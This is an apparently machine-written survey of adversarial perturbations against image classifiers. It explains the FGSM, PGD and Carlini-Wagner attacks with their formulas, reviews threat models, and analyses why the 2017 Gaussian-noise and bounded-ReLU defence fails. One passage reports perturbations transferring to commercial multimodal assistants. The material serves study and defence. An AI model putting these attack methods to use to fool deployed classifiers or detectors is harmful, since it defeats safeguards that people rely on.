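# Defending neural networks against adversarial perturbations by stabilising predictions and strengthening weak points

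## Adversarial perturbations and what a stable prediction means

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, after altering photographs by amounts a person could not see and finding that image-recognition networks assigned the altered pictures to the wrong class. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image network, by shifting each colour value by 0.007 on the network's scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

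Researchers have answered with two broad kinds of defence. One tries to keep the prediction constant in a neighbourhood of each input. The other looks for the inputs, directions, classes or internal units where a small change does the most damage, and strengthens those. The interest is partly in security, since someone may profit from getting a malicious file past a detector, and partly in testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a random test of a million has just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who searches for the failure is much more likely to find it.

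### Scores, slopes and distances

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a list x of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each colour value is stored as one of 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart after scaling. MNIST, the other collection common in this literature, contains grey images of handwritten digits with 784 numbers each.

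The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Class i, with logit zᵢ, gets probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. With two classes and a logit gap of 4 (the right class's logit minus the other's), the right class gets a probability of about 98%. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. An attacker keeps the network fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

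To do that, the attacker needs the input gradient, a list of 3,072 slopes, one per colour value. Each slope is the rate at which a logit or the loss changes as that colour value changes. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes.

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm, so a budget such as 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

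The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the logit gap has a Lipschitz constant of 200 with respect to the ℓ∞ norm, then changing every pixel value by 0.01 changes the gap by at most 2. For a smooth function, the constant equals the largest size of its gradient over all inputs. The gradient's size is measured in the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ changes, because the effects of many small pixel changes add up, and in the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 changes.

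A prediction is stable at x, for a given norm and budget, if every permitted x + δ receives the same class as x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) expresses the same idea as a distance, defining a classifier's robustness at x as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Stability alone is of little use, because a classifier that gives every image the same class is perfectly stable. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that small networks trained against a strong attack collapsed into giving every image the same class. Papers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget.

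### Three attacks

Finding the worst permitted perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss at x, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Clipping then returns any value outside [0,1] to the valid range. One step is often enough to change the prediction because small changes to many pixels add up. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For logistic regression, the step is exactly the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the step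 at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small signed step of size α, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. After each step a projection, written Π, pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

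On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Repeating the step made the attack much stronger. With ordinary training, their larger network was 95.2% accurate on clean images, 32.7% against FGSM and 3.5% against twenty steps of PGD. When they trained the same architecture on FGSM perturbations, it scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD, because it had learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment cannot rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

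Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds. The attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( largest rival logit − logit of t, 0 )

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until the target's logit is at least as large as every other logit, and then it is zero. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image stays in its original class, and if it is too large, the distance term has almost no effect. A binary search finds a value near the smallest that works, and the attack keeps the successful image closest to the original. Among seven candidates for f, the best and worst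 differed by a factor of three in the quality of the result, and the worst was cross-entropy, the usual choice until then. The attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, so they suit a white-box attacker, who knows the model, its parameters and its defence. A transfer attacker lacks that access, so they build the perturbation on a substitute model and submit the perturbed input to the target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes. A query-only attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its outputs, which may be probabilities or only the predicted class, to build the perturbation.

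A network's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on how much access the attacker has. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD, and its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Seven-step PGD with full access to the network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations built on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and perturbations built on a copy trained only on clean images reduced it only to 86.0%.

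Defenders usually assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues base this convention on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as freshly drawn random numbers, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of broken defences, sets a lower minimum, under which any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. Attackers with less access are still a practical concern. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image encoders and found that the perturbed pictures also misled commercial systems whose weights the researchers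 had never seen, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### The first-order distance to a wrong answer

How large a budget does the attacker need? Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give an estimate that also sorts the available defences. Let y be the right class and j a rival, and let g = ∇z_y − ∇z_j be the difference between the input gradients of their logits. If the network behaves linearly near x, a perturbation δ changes the logit gap to

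(z_y − z_j) + δ · g

The attacker wants this below zero. Within an ℓ∞ budget, the best choice moves every pixel by ε against the sign of g, which lowers the gap by ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. The rival therefore wins once

ε > (z_y − z_j) / ‖g‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap and the denominator is the gradient gap. The smallest ratio over all rival classes estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer. *DeepFool* had used the same ratio four years earlier in an attack that takes the linear step, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes.

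Suppose the logit gap is 4 and the gradient gap is 200. The estimated distance is then 4/200 = 0.02, or about 5/255. An attacker with the common budget of 8/255 can reduce the logit gap by about 6.3, which is enough to change the prediction. To resist that budget with the same logit gap, the network would need a gradient gap below about 127.

Random noise of similar size barely affects the same prediction, because random changes mostly cancel, whereas the attacker's changes all push the gap in the same direction. If every pixel receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the gap in the linear approximation stays positive with probability Φ( gap / (σ‖g‖₂) ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. If the gradient gap of 200 is spread evenly over 3,072 values, ‖g‖₂ is about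 3.6. With σ = 8/255, the gap then has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so the noise would have to shift it by about 35 standard deviations to change the prediction.

A defender can raise the ratio, and so make a prediction more stable, by widening the logit gap, shrinking the gradients, or aligning the gradients of the different classes so that whatever lowers the right logit lowers its rivals too. Widening the logit gap doesn't help if the gradients grow in proportion. For example, multiplying all logits by ten raises the gap from 4 to 40 and the gradient gap from 200 to 2,000, so the distance stays at 0.02 and the network becomes more confident but no more robust. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent when its logit gaps rank inputs in the same order as their true distances to a wrong answer, and treats this as a property to check on each model.

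Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs recomputed against its current state, shrinks the logit gap but succeeds because it shrinks the gradient gap far more. This led them to imitate the effect with regularisers that need less computation, such as logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly.

### How well the estimate predicts

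They tested the formula by comparing the share of test images whose estimated distance exceeded the budget with the accuracy under real attacks on the cross-entropy loss and on the logits.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy after attack on loss | Accuracy after attack on logits | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 7.05% | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 95.25% | 95.41% | 56.73% |
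| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 13.33% | 10.64% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 56.22% | 55.57% | 54.97% |

The formula closely matches the measured figures in the last row, which are for one-step FGSM. Against 20-step PGD, a stronger attack, the same network kept only 45.84% to 46.90%, eight or nine points below the formula's prediction. This fits the derivation, which assumes a single straight step.

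On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the estimate was off by nearly 39 points in the other direction. Shafahi and colleagues describe it as a good ballpark figure for MNIST even after adversarial training, which is too favourable. A stronger attack does not close the gap. In the hardest white-box test that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST network, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, accuracy was still 89.3%.

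The formula was probably inaccurate here because the budget is large. It uses slopes measured at the clean image, but a budget of 0.3 lets each pixel change by almost a third of the range from black to white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST networks had been reduced to three thresholds, which ignore a pixel until it passes a certain brightness. The slope on one side of a threshold is a poor guide to the slope on the other. MNIST pixels are also nearly all black or white, and a black pixel cannot get darker. The formula counts such impossible changes at full value, which would make it too pessimistic, as it was here.

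The evidence on how close networks are to linear is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But Carlini and Wagner followed the line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Their perturbations were the smallest they could find, and over such short distances many slight bends can add up to a nearly straight line.

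Asking whether a prediction is stable makes little sense when the perturbation budget is very large, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues rejected an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which was tested only against FGSM.

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) turns the estimate into a proof by replacing the gradient gap at x with the largest gradient gap anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. The prediction then cannot change within the resulting distance or R, whichever is smaller. If the gradient gap in the example is 200 at the image but reaches 500 elsewhere in a ball of radius 0.02, the estimated distance of 0.02 falls to a guaranteed distance of 0.008, about 2/255. The guarantee is exact for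 linear classifiers. For networks, the largest gradient gap is hard to bound. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for one hidden layer and warned that the computation needed rises rapidly with depth.

### What a complete claim states

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a wrong answer, and a proof gives a lower bound, the certified radius. A failed attack shows much less, because the attack may have been weak, or the defence may cause gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker while adversarial perturbations still exist.

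A robustness claim therefore has to specify the data, the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the kind of evidence. For example, the main CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues is that their network correctly classifies 45.8% of the 10,000 test images under a white-box attack of 20 PGD steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Because this figure comes from an attack, it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it. Many later papers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, instead of a single attack. If the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, such as classifying malware as harmless, the claim should also specify that goal.

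These details also determine what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence claims stability up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, only a perturbation within that limit refutes the claim, though a successful attack in another norm may show that the defence has little practical use. Success rates from different threat models can't be compared directly either, a warning that *Physical AI* (2026) repeats for robots and other embodied systems. Norm budgets are only a stand-in for what real attackers do, which may include rotating an image or covering part of it. Carlini and colleagues defend them as a necessary test because a model that fails on small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail in real use, even though passing doesn't guarantee success there.

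## Training with Gaussian noise and bounded activations

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) of IBM Research Ireland proposed a defence that does not depend on any particular attack. They wanted to "reinforce common weak points of deep networks" and to make predictions more stable by smoothing the function a network learns. They replaced the network's activation function with one that has an upper limit, and trained the network on images with Gaussian noise added. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that an existing attack succeeded against the defence on every image.

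### Two diagnoses and two remedies

The first diagnosis was that errors accumulate from layer to layer. Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum on unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. A small change to the input can therefore grow through the layers until it switches on the wrong units near the output, and softmax then magnifies the difference.

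As a remedy, Zantedeschi and colleagues adopted the bounded ReLU (BReLU), which other researchers had introduced a year earlier to make training more stable. For a weighted sum a and a cut-off t, it returns

f_t(a) = 0 if a < 0; a if 0 ≤ a < t; t if a ≥ t

The cut-off t should suit the range of the inputs. If t is too small, the units block information that the network needs, and if it is too large, BReLU behaves like ReLU. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they set t = 1.

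The second diagnosis was that networks make confident predictions in regions where they have seen no data. Zantedeschi and colleagues doubted that adversarial training could fix this, because it usually strengthens the model in only one direction per image and may make the loss steeper in the others. Random noise covers many directions. They therefore proposed to minimise the expected loss over normally distributed noise, a method known as Gaussian augmentation:

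min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_Δx [ J(θ, x + Δx, y) ], where Δx ~ N(0, σ²)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, J the loss, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. The inner expectation cannot be computed exactly, so they replaced it with an average over ten noisy copies of each image. They suggested that σ should roughly match the largest perturbation a viewer would not notice, and used 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05, or about 13/255, for CIFAR-10.

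They also bounded how far such an average can be from the true expected loss. For N copies, the chance of an error of s or more is at most exp(−s²N / 2σ²). A bound of this form holds if the loss never changes by more than the distance the input moves. It applies only to the average, which can be accurate even if the loss is enormous at a rare point.

They preferred Gaussian noise to uniform noise because they expected it to make the model's confidence fall gradually with distance from each training point. To show the effect, they trained a small network on two artificial two-dimensional data sets, one of two concentric circles and one of two interlocking half-moons. For each original point, they added one made either by an attack or by random noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 gave the smoothest change in confidence without hurting accuracy.

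Two-dimensional pictures are a poor guide to the effect of training with Gaussian noise. Every noisy copy keeps its original label, so training pushes the network towards full confidence at each copy and lowers confidence only where copies from different classes overlap. In two dimensions, noise with σ = 0.3 fills the gap between the classes, but in 3,072 dimensions a few copies of each image leave nearly all of the space around it empty.

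### The original experiments

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with a simple network of three convolutional layers. They compared it with four others:

- feature squeezing, which reduces the number of grey or colour levels in the image
- label smoothing, which gives the right class a target of 0.9 instead of 1
- adversarial training on one-step FGSM perturbations
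- virtual adversarial training, which penalises the change in the predicted probabilities along the direction where they change fastest

In one white-box test, they increased an FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed, then divided the size of the perturbation by the length of the image vector and averaged the result over the images. They do not name the data set for this test. On MNIST, they also estimated how smooth the model was by measuring the average ℓ2 length of the loss gradient at the test images.

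| Defence | Accuracy (%) | Mean relative perturbation | Loss gradient on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.07 | 0.202 | 0.0609 |
| Feature squeezing | 35.61 | 0.143 | 0.1215 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06 | 0.152 | 0.2289 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44 | 0.226 | 0.0748 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32 | 0.308 | 0.0741 |
| Noise with ReLU | 73.96 | 0.440 | 0.0244 |
| Noise with BReLU | 69.56 | 0.471 | 0.0753 |

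The full defence more than doubled the perturbation that FGSM needed to cause a misclassification. But combining the two remedies did not improve every measure. Noise alone cut the loss gradient by more than half, and adding BReLU then tripled it, leaving it higher than in the undefended network. A small loss gradient is also weak evidence of stability, because the gradient shrinks whenever the network becomes more confident, even if the distance to a wrong answer stays the same.

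BReLU alone gave mixed results. Under white-box FGSM attacks on MNIST with ε = 0.1, it raised the simple network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74%. In a residual network, which has a shortcut around some of its layers, it lowered accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%. Zantedeschi and colleagues took the residual network's weakness as support for their idea that errors accumulate, and ran the remaining comparisons on the simple network.

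They also used stronger attacks: DeepFool, the ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, and JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time. But they generated all of these perturbations on an undefended residual network and transferred them to the defended one. On MNIST, the full defence raised accuracy under the transferred Carlini–Wagner attack from 93.10% to 98.03%. The largest gain came under an attack that takes a random step before FGSM. Noise training raised accuracy under this attack from 40.70% to 80.25%, but feature squeezing reached 91.09%.

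On CIFAR-10, the defence beat its rivals in every transfer test, but it did not always beat having no defence:

| Transferred attack, CIFAR-10 | No defence | Noise with ReLU | Noise with BReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.55% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 57.22% | 71.93% | 69.43% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% | 74.97% |
| JSMA | 76.85% | 76.45% | 74.73% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.79% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

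DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack stop at about the smallest change that fools the network they run on, so their perturbations have little margin for fooling another network. High accuracy in these rows is therefore almost no evidence of how well the defended network would resist the same attacks if they had access to it. Zantedeschi and colleagues gave white-box access only to variants of FGSM.

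### A bound that excludes nothing

They supported BReLU with a theoretical argument as well. For a ReLU network F, the change in the output obeys

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

where M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a BReLU network, they gave the bound

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

where **1** is a vector of ones. They concluded that BReLU makes the network more stable, since for small enough t this bound is tighter and does not depend on the learned weights.

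The bound does not shrink as the perturbation shrinks, so it gives no special protection against small changes. It is also too loose to be useful. With ten classes and the ℓ2 norm, ‖**1**‖ is √10, so at t = 1 the bound on the difference between outputs is about 3.16. But the outputs are lists of probabilities, which can differ by at most √2, or about 1.41. Even a move from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another stays within the bound, so it does not rule out any change of prediction.

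Lowering the cut-off t does not fix the argument, because t limits only the hidden units. The final layer can still multiply their outputs by weights of any size before softmax turns them into probabilities. The prediction can also change without a large change in the output. With two classes and 98% confidence, an even split is a Euclidean distance of only 0.68 away.

The cut-off need not restrict the network. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. If pixel values are bounded, one can therefore shrink the weights and biases of a ReLU network's early layers until every hidden unit stays below t, then enlarge the final weights to compensate. The resulting BReLU network computes the same function and has the same adversarial perturbations. Training may not produce such a network, but the architecture allows it.

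BReLU is also poorly suited to the problem Zantedeschi and colleagues described, in which errors accumulate. An attacker can shift thousands of sums by small amounts, and BReLU passes on each shift unchanged if the sum stays between 0 and t. These errors can still accumulate because the cut-off stops only shifts that push a sum past t.

### An unmodified attack succeeds every time

Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the source code, so they re-implemented the defence from its description, with t = 1 and the same noise levels. They drew fresh noise for each training image. They then ran their existing ℓ2 attack unchanged on the first 1,000 test images of each data set. For every image, they picked a wrong class at random and looked for the smallest perturbation that made the network predict it, and the attack always succeeded.

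| Network | Mean ℓ2 distortion, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| BReLU only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise and BReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The full defence raised the mean distortion by 26% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of this increase came from training with noise. BReLU alone raised the distortion by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. When added to a network trained with noise, it slightly reduced the distortion on MNIST and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner noted that the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues raises the distortion much more. Zantedeschi and colleagues had compared their defence only with the weaker FGSM version.

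The defence's creators argued that an attacker would need perturbations large enough for a person to see. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this was not a promise of perfect security, so a 100% success rate would not by itself refute it. But the attack's ℓ2 distortion of 0.67, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 3/255, compared with 2.6/255 for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner judged the perturbed images no easier to spot than those that fool an ordinary network.

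The two sets of results probably differ mostly because the attacks differ. FGSM searches in a single direction, so it can need a large perturbation to fool a network even when the Carlini–Wagner attack can find a smaller one in another direction. The comparison isn't exact, because the re-implemented networks may differ from the originals and the two teams measured distortion differently. Still, an increase of 20% to 26% under the stronger attack makes the doubling that FGSM suggested unlikely.

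### Why the noise misses the dangerous points

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on Gaussian noise doesn't teach the network to handle adversarial changes, even though the noise is much larger. A noise vector with standard deviation σ on each of n values has a typical length of σ√n. Here that is 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8, which is five times the mean adversarial distortion of 0.56.

Suppose that the boundary between the right class and a wrong one is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r from the image. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so its component in that one direction is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The other 3,071 components make the noise vector long but move the image parallel to the boundary. Noise therefore crosses the boundary with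 probability

Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ is defined as before.

With r = 0.56 and σ = 0.05, the boundary is about 11 standard deviations away, and the probability that a noisy sample crosses it is roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Ten noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images give half a million samples. Even a thousand fresh sets of that size would almost certainly contain no sample beyond the boundary, so training would not correct the network there. On MNIST, with r = 2.04 and σ = 0.3, the boundary is 6.8 standard deviations away and the probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹², which is still far too small to matter.

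The same geometry holds more generally. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of Classifiers*, considered an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. If the boundary is flat or only slightly curved, the smallest successful perturbation in that subspace is longer than the unrestricted one by a factor of about √(d/m). On CIFAR-10, this factor is about 55 for a single random direction and about 5.5 for a random subspace of 100 dimensions, so even an attacker confined to 3% of the dimensions can succeed with a much smaller perturbation than random noise needs.

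A defender could choose stronger noise, but for 1% of the noisy copies to cross a flat boundary at distance 0.56, σ would have to be about 0.24, or 61/255 on every colour value, which hides much of the detail in a small image. A network trained on strong noise can also generalise poorly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. An ordinary network scores about 95% on clean test images.

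The figure of 11 standard deviations overstates how isolated the errors are, because it uses the mean distance to a randomly chosen class. The nearest wrong class is usually closer, and some images lie much nearer to a boundary than others. In one CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified the image as "frog" in 0.21% of samples with noise of σ = 0.04, and PGD found an error in that direction at a distance of 0.159. For such an image, noise training would include some misclassified samples and could correct those errors.

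Real boundaries are also curved, whereas the formula assumes a flat one. If the region of wrong answers curves around the image, noise will land in it more often than the formula predicts, and if the region is a small pocket, less often. In the example above, a flat boundary with that error rate would lie at about 0.11, noticeably closer than the error that PGD found. (Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which would correspond to an error rate of 2.1%.) The formula also describes a fixed network, while training moves the boundary. Training with noise can move the boundary even when no noisy image crosses it, by changing the network's slopes near the training images.

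### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out this effect long before the literature on adversarial perturbations began. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that favours smooth functions. To see the connection, write the noise on pixel i as ξᵢ and expand the loss around the clean image:

J(x + ξ) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂J/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²J/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

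Averaging over the noise removes the first-order term, because each ξᵢ is negative as often as it is positive. The products of different pixels' noise cancel for the same reason. The squares remain, each with an average of σ², which leaves

J(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²J/∂xᵢ²

For a squared-error loss, the remaining term contains the squared slopes of the network's outputs plus a part that depends on their curvature. Bishop showed that the curvature part vanishes, to this order, at the solution that minimises the total loss. Training with noise then has the same solution as training without noise on a loss with the added penalty

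(σ²/2) Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

where yₖ is the network's k-th output. The result assumes small noise and a large data set. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a modern version for networks that fit their training points almost exactly. In that case the errors that multiply the curvature are close to zero, and training favours functions that are flat around the data.

Flatter functions should be more stable, so the second remedy of Zantedeschi and colleagues has a sound basis. The difficulty is the size of the effect. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, for which Bishop found a similar penalty with each squared slope divided by y(1 − y). With two classes, y is a function of the logit gap, and the penalty becomes

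(σ²/2) · y(1 − y) · ‖g‖₂²

where g is the difference between the two logits' gradients. The factor y(1 − y) approaches zero as the network becomes confident. A network can therefore escape the penalty by enlarging its logits, which leaves the distance to a wrong answer unchanged.

The earlier example network, with a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 200, has ‖g‖₂ of about 3.6 and a loss of 0.018. With σ = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.0003, yet in the linear approximation an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can raise the loss to about 2.4. Fixing this weakness would barely reduce the average noisy loss, which is all the optimiser minimises. On MNIST, with σ = 0.3, the factor σ² is 36 times larger, which may help explain why the defence gained somewhat more there.

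Noise acts mainly through this penalty, so a defender can apply the penalty or another formula directly instead of sampling noise. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) reports that a regulariser based on analytic expressions for the effect of Gaussian noise outperformed noise augmentation, without training the network on any noisy images.

Making a network too insensitive to changes in its input creates a different weakness. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained networks to find the corners of a cube from a 41 × 41-pixel picture. The cube could only shift and rotate, so Avrutskiy could calculate how the correct answer should change for any small change to the picture. As the training noise increased, the network became steadily less sensitive to meaningless changes. But from σ = 0.1, its overall vulnerability began to rise, because an attacker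 could alter the cube itself and the network would fail to respond. The most robust network had trained with σ = 0.095. Penalising the network's slopes directly led to the same trade-off, and the best result was slightly worse.

Noise training reduced accuracy in these experiments too. With σ = 0.055, the error on clean test pictures rose from 0.43% to 2.47% for a network with 4 million weights. Extra capacity made the results worse. The largest network had a sensitivity of 8.2% at its training pictures but 15.7% at new ones, so its output had become flat mainly around the training pictures.

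### Errors in noise and the distance to an attack

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies receive a wrong answer, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. By the formula, the nearest error is then 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, so the random perturbation is more than 20 times as large as the adversarial one.

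They checked how well real networks follow this relationship. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most points lay close to the line for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial perturbations do not need an unusual explanation, because a network that makes occasional mistakes in large random noise should be expected to have errors very near the clean image.

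The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports a related conclusion without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. If a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is greatest when the boundary is flat. With σ = 0.1, for example, the error rate must be below 3 in 10 million for this median distance to reach 0.5. The theorem applies to noisy images and does not limit how far a clean image can be from an error.

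Training on noise improved adversarial robustness only moderately in their experiments, which used noise levels up to σ = 0.4, far above the 0.05 of the 2017 defence. Noise training mainly raised the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while PGD adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest error. One of the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues was an exception. It resisted small adversarial perturbations but handled noise no better than before, and its boundaries are far from flat.

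Ford and colleagues suggest a quick check based on this link. They tested several published defences that had appeared to work only because they masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring accuracy in noise requires no attack, so a defence's creators can run the test even when gradients are masked. Passing it proves little, since training on noise improves accuracy in noise almost by design. The MNIST network also shows that a defence can fail the test and still resist small perturbations.

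Noise training also has uneven benefits for image quality problems. On a benchmark of common corruptions of ImageNet photographs, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, but accuracy on images with fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%. The noise-trained network was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate when images with this kind of noise were then compressed as JPEGs.

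### Noise training under current attacks

Gaussian augmentation remains easy to apply. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae et al., 2018) includes it as a ready-made component of an open-source library and lists its independence from the attack strategy as an important advantage. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) finds that adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images substantially reduces the loss on test images with random noise, but that noise as strong as σ = 0.5 begins to do harm.

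Under strong attacks, the evidence is much less favourable. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models to compare robustness to random and adversarial perturbations. Their results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 show how much the two can differ. The random noise column gives the average share of random perturbations, uniform within ±0.1, that left a correct classification unchanged.

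| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 61.65% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 82.32% | 0.0% |
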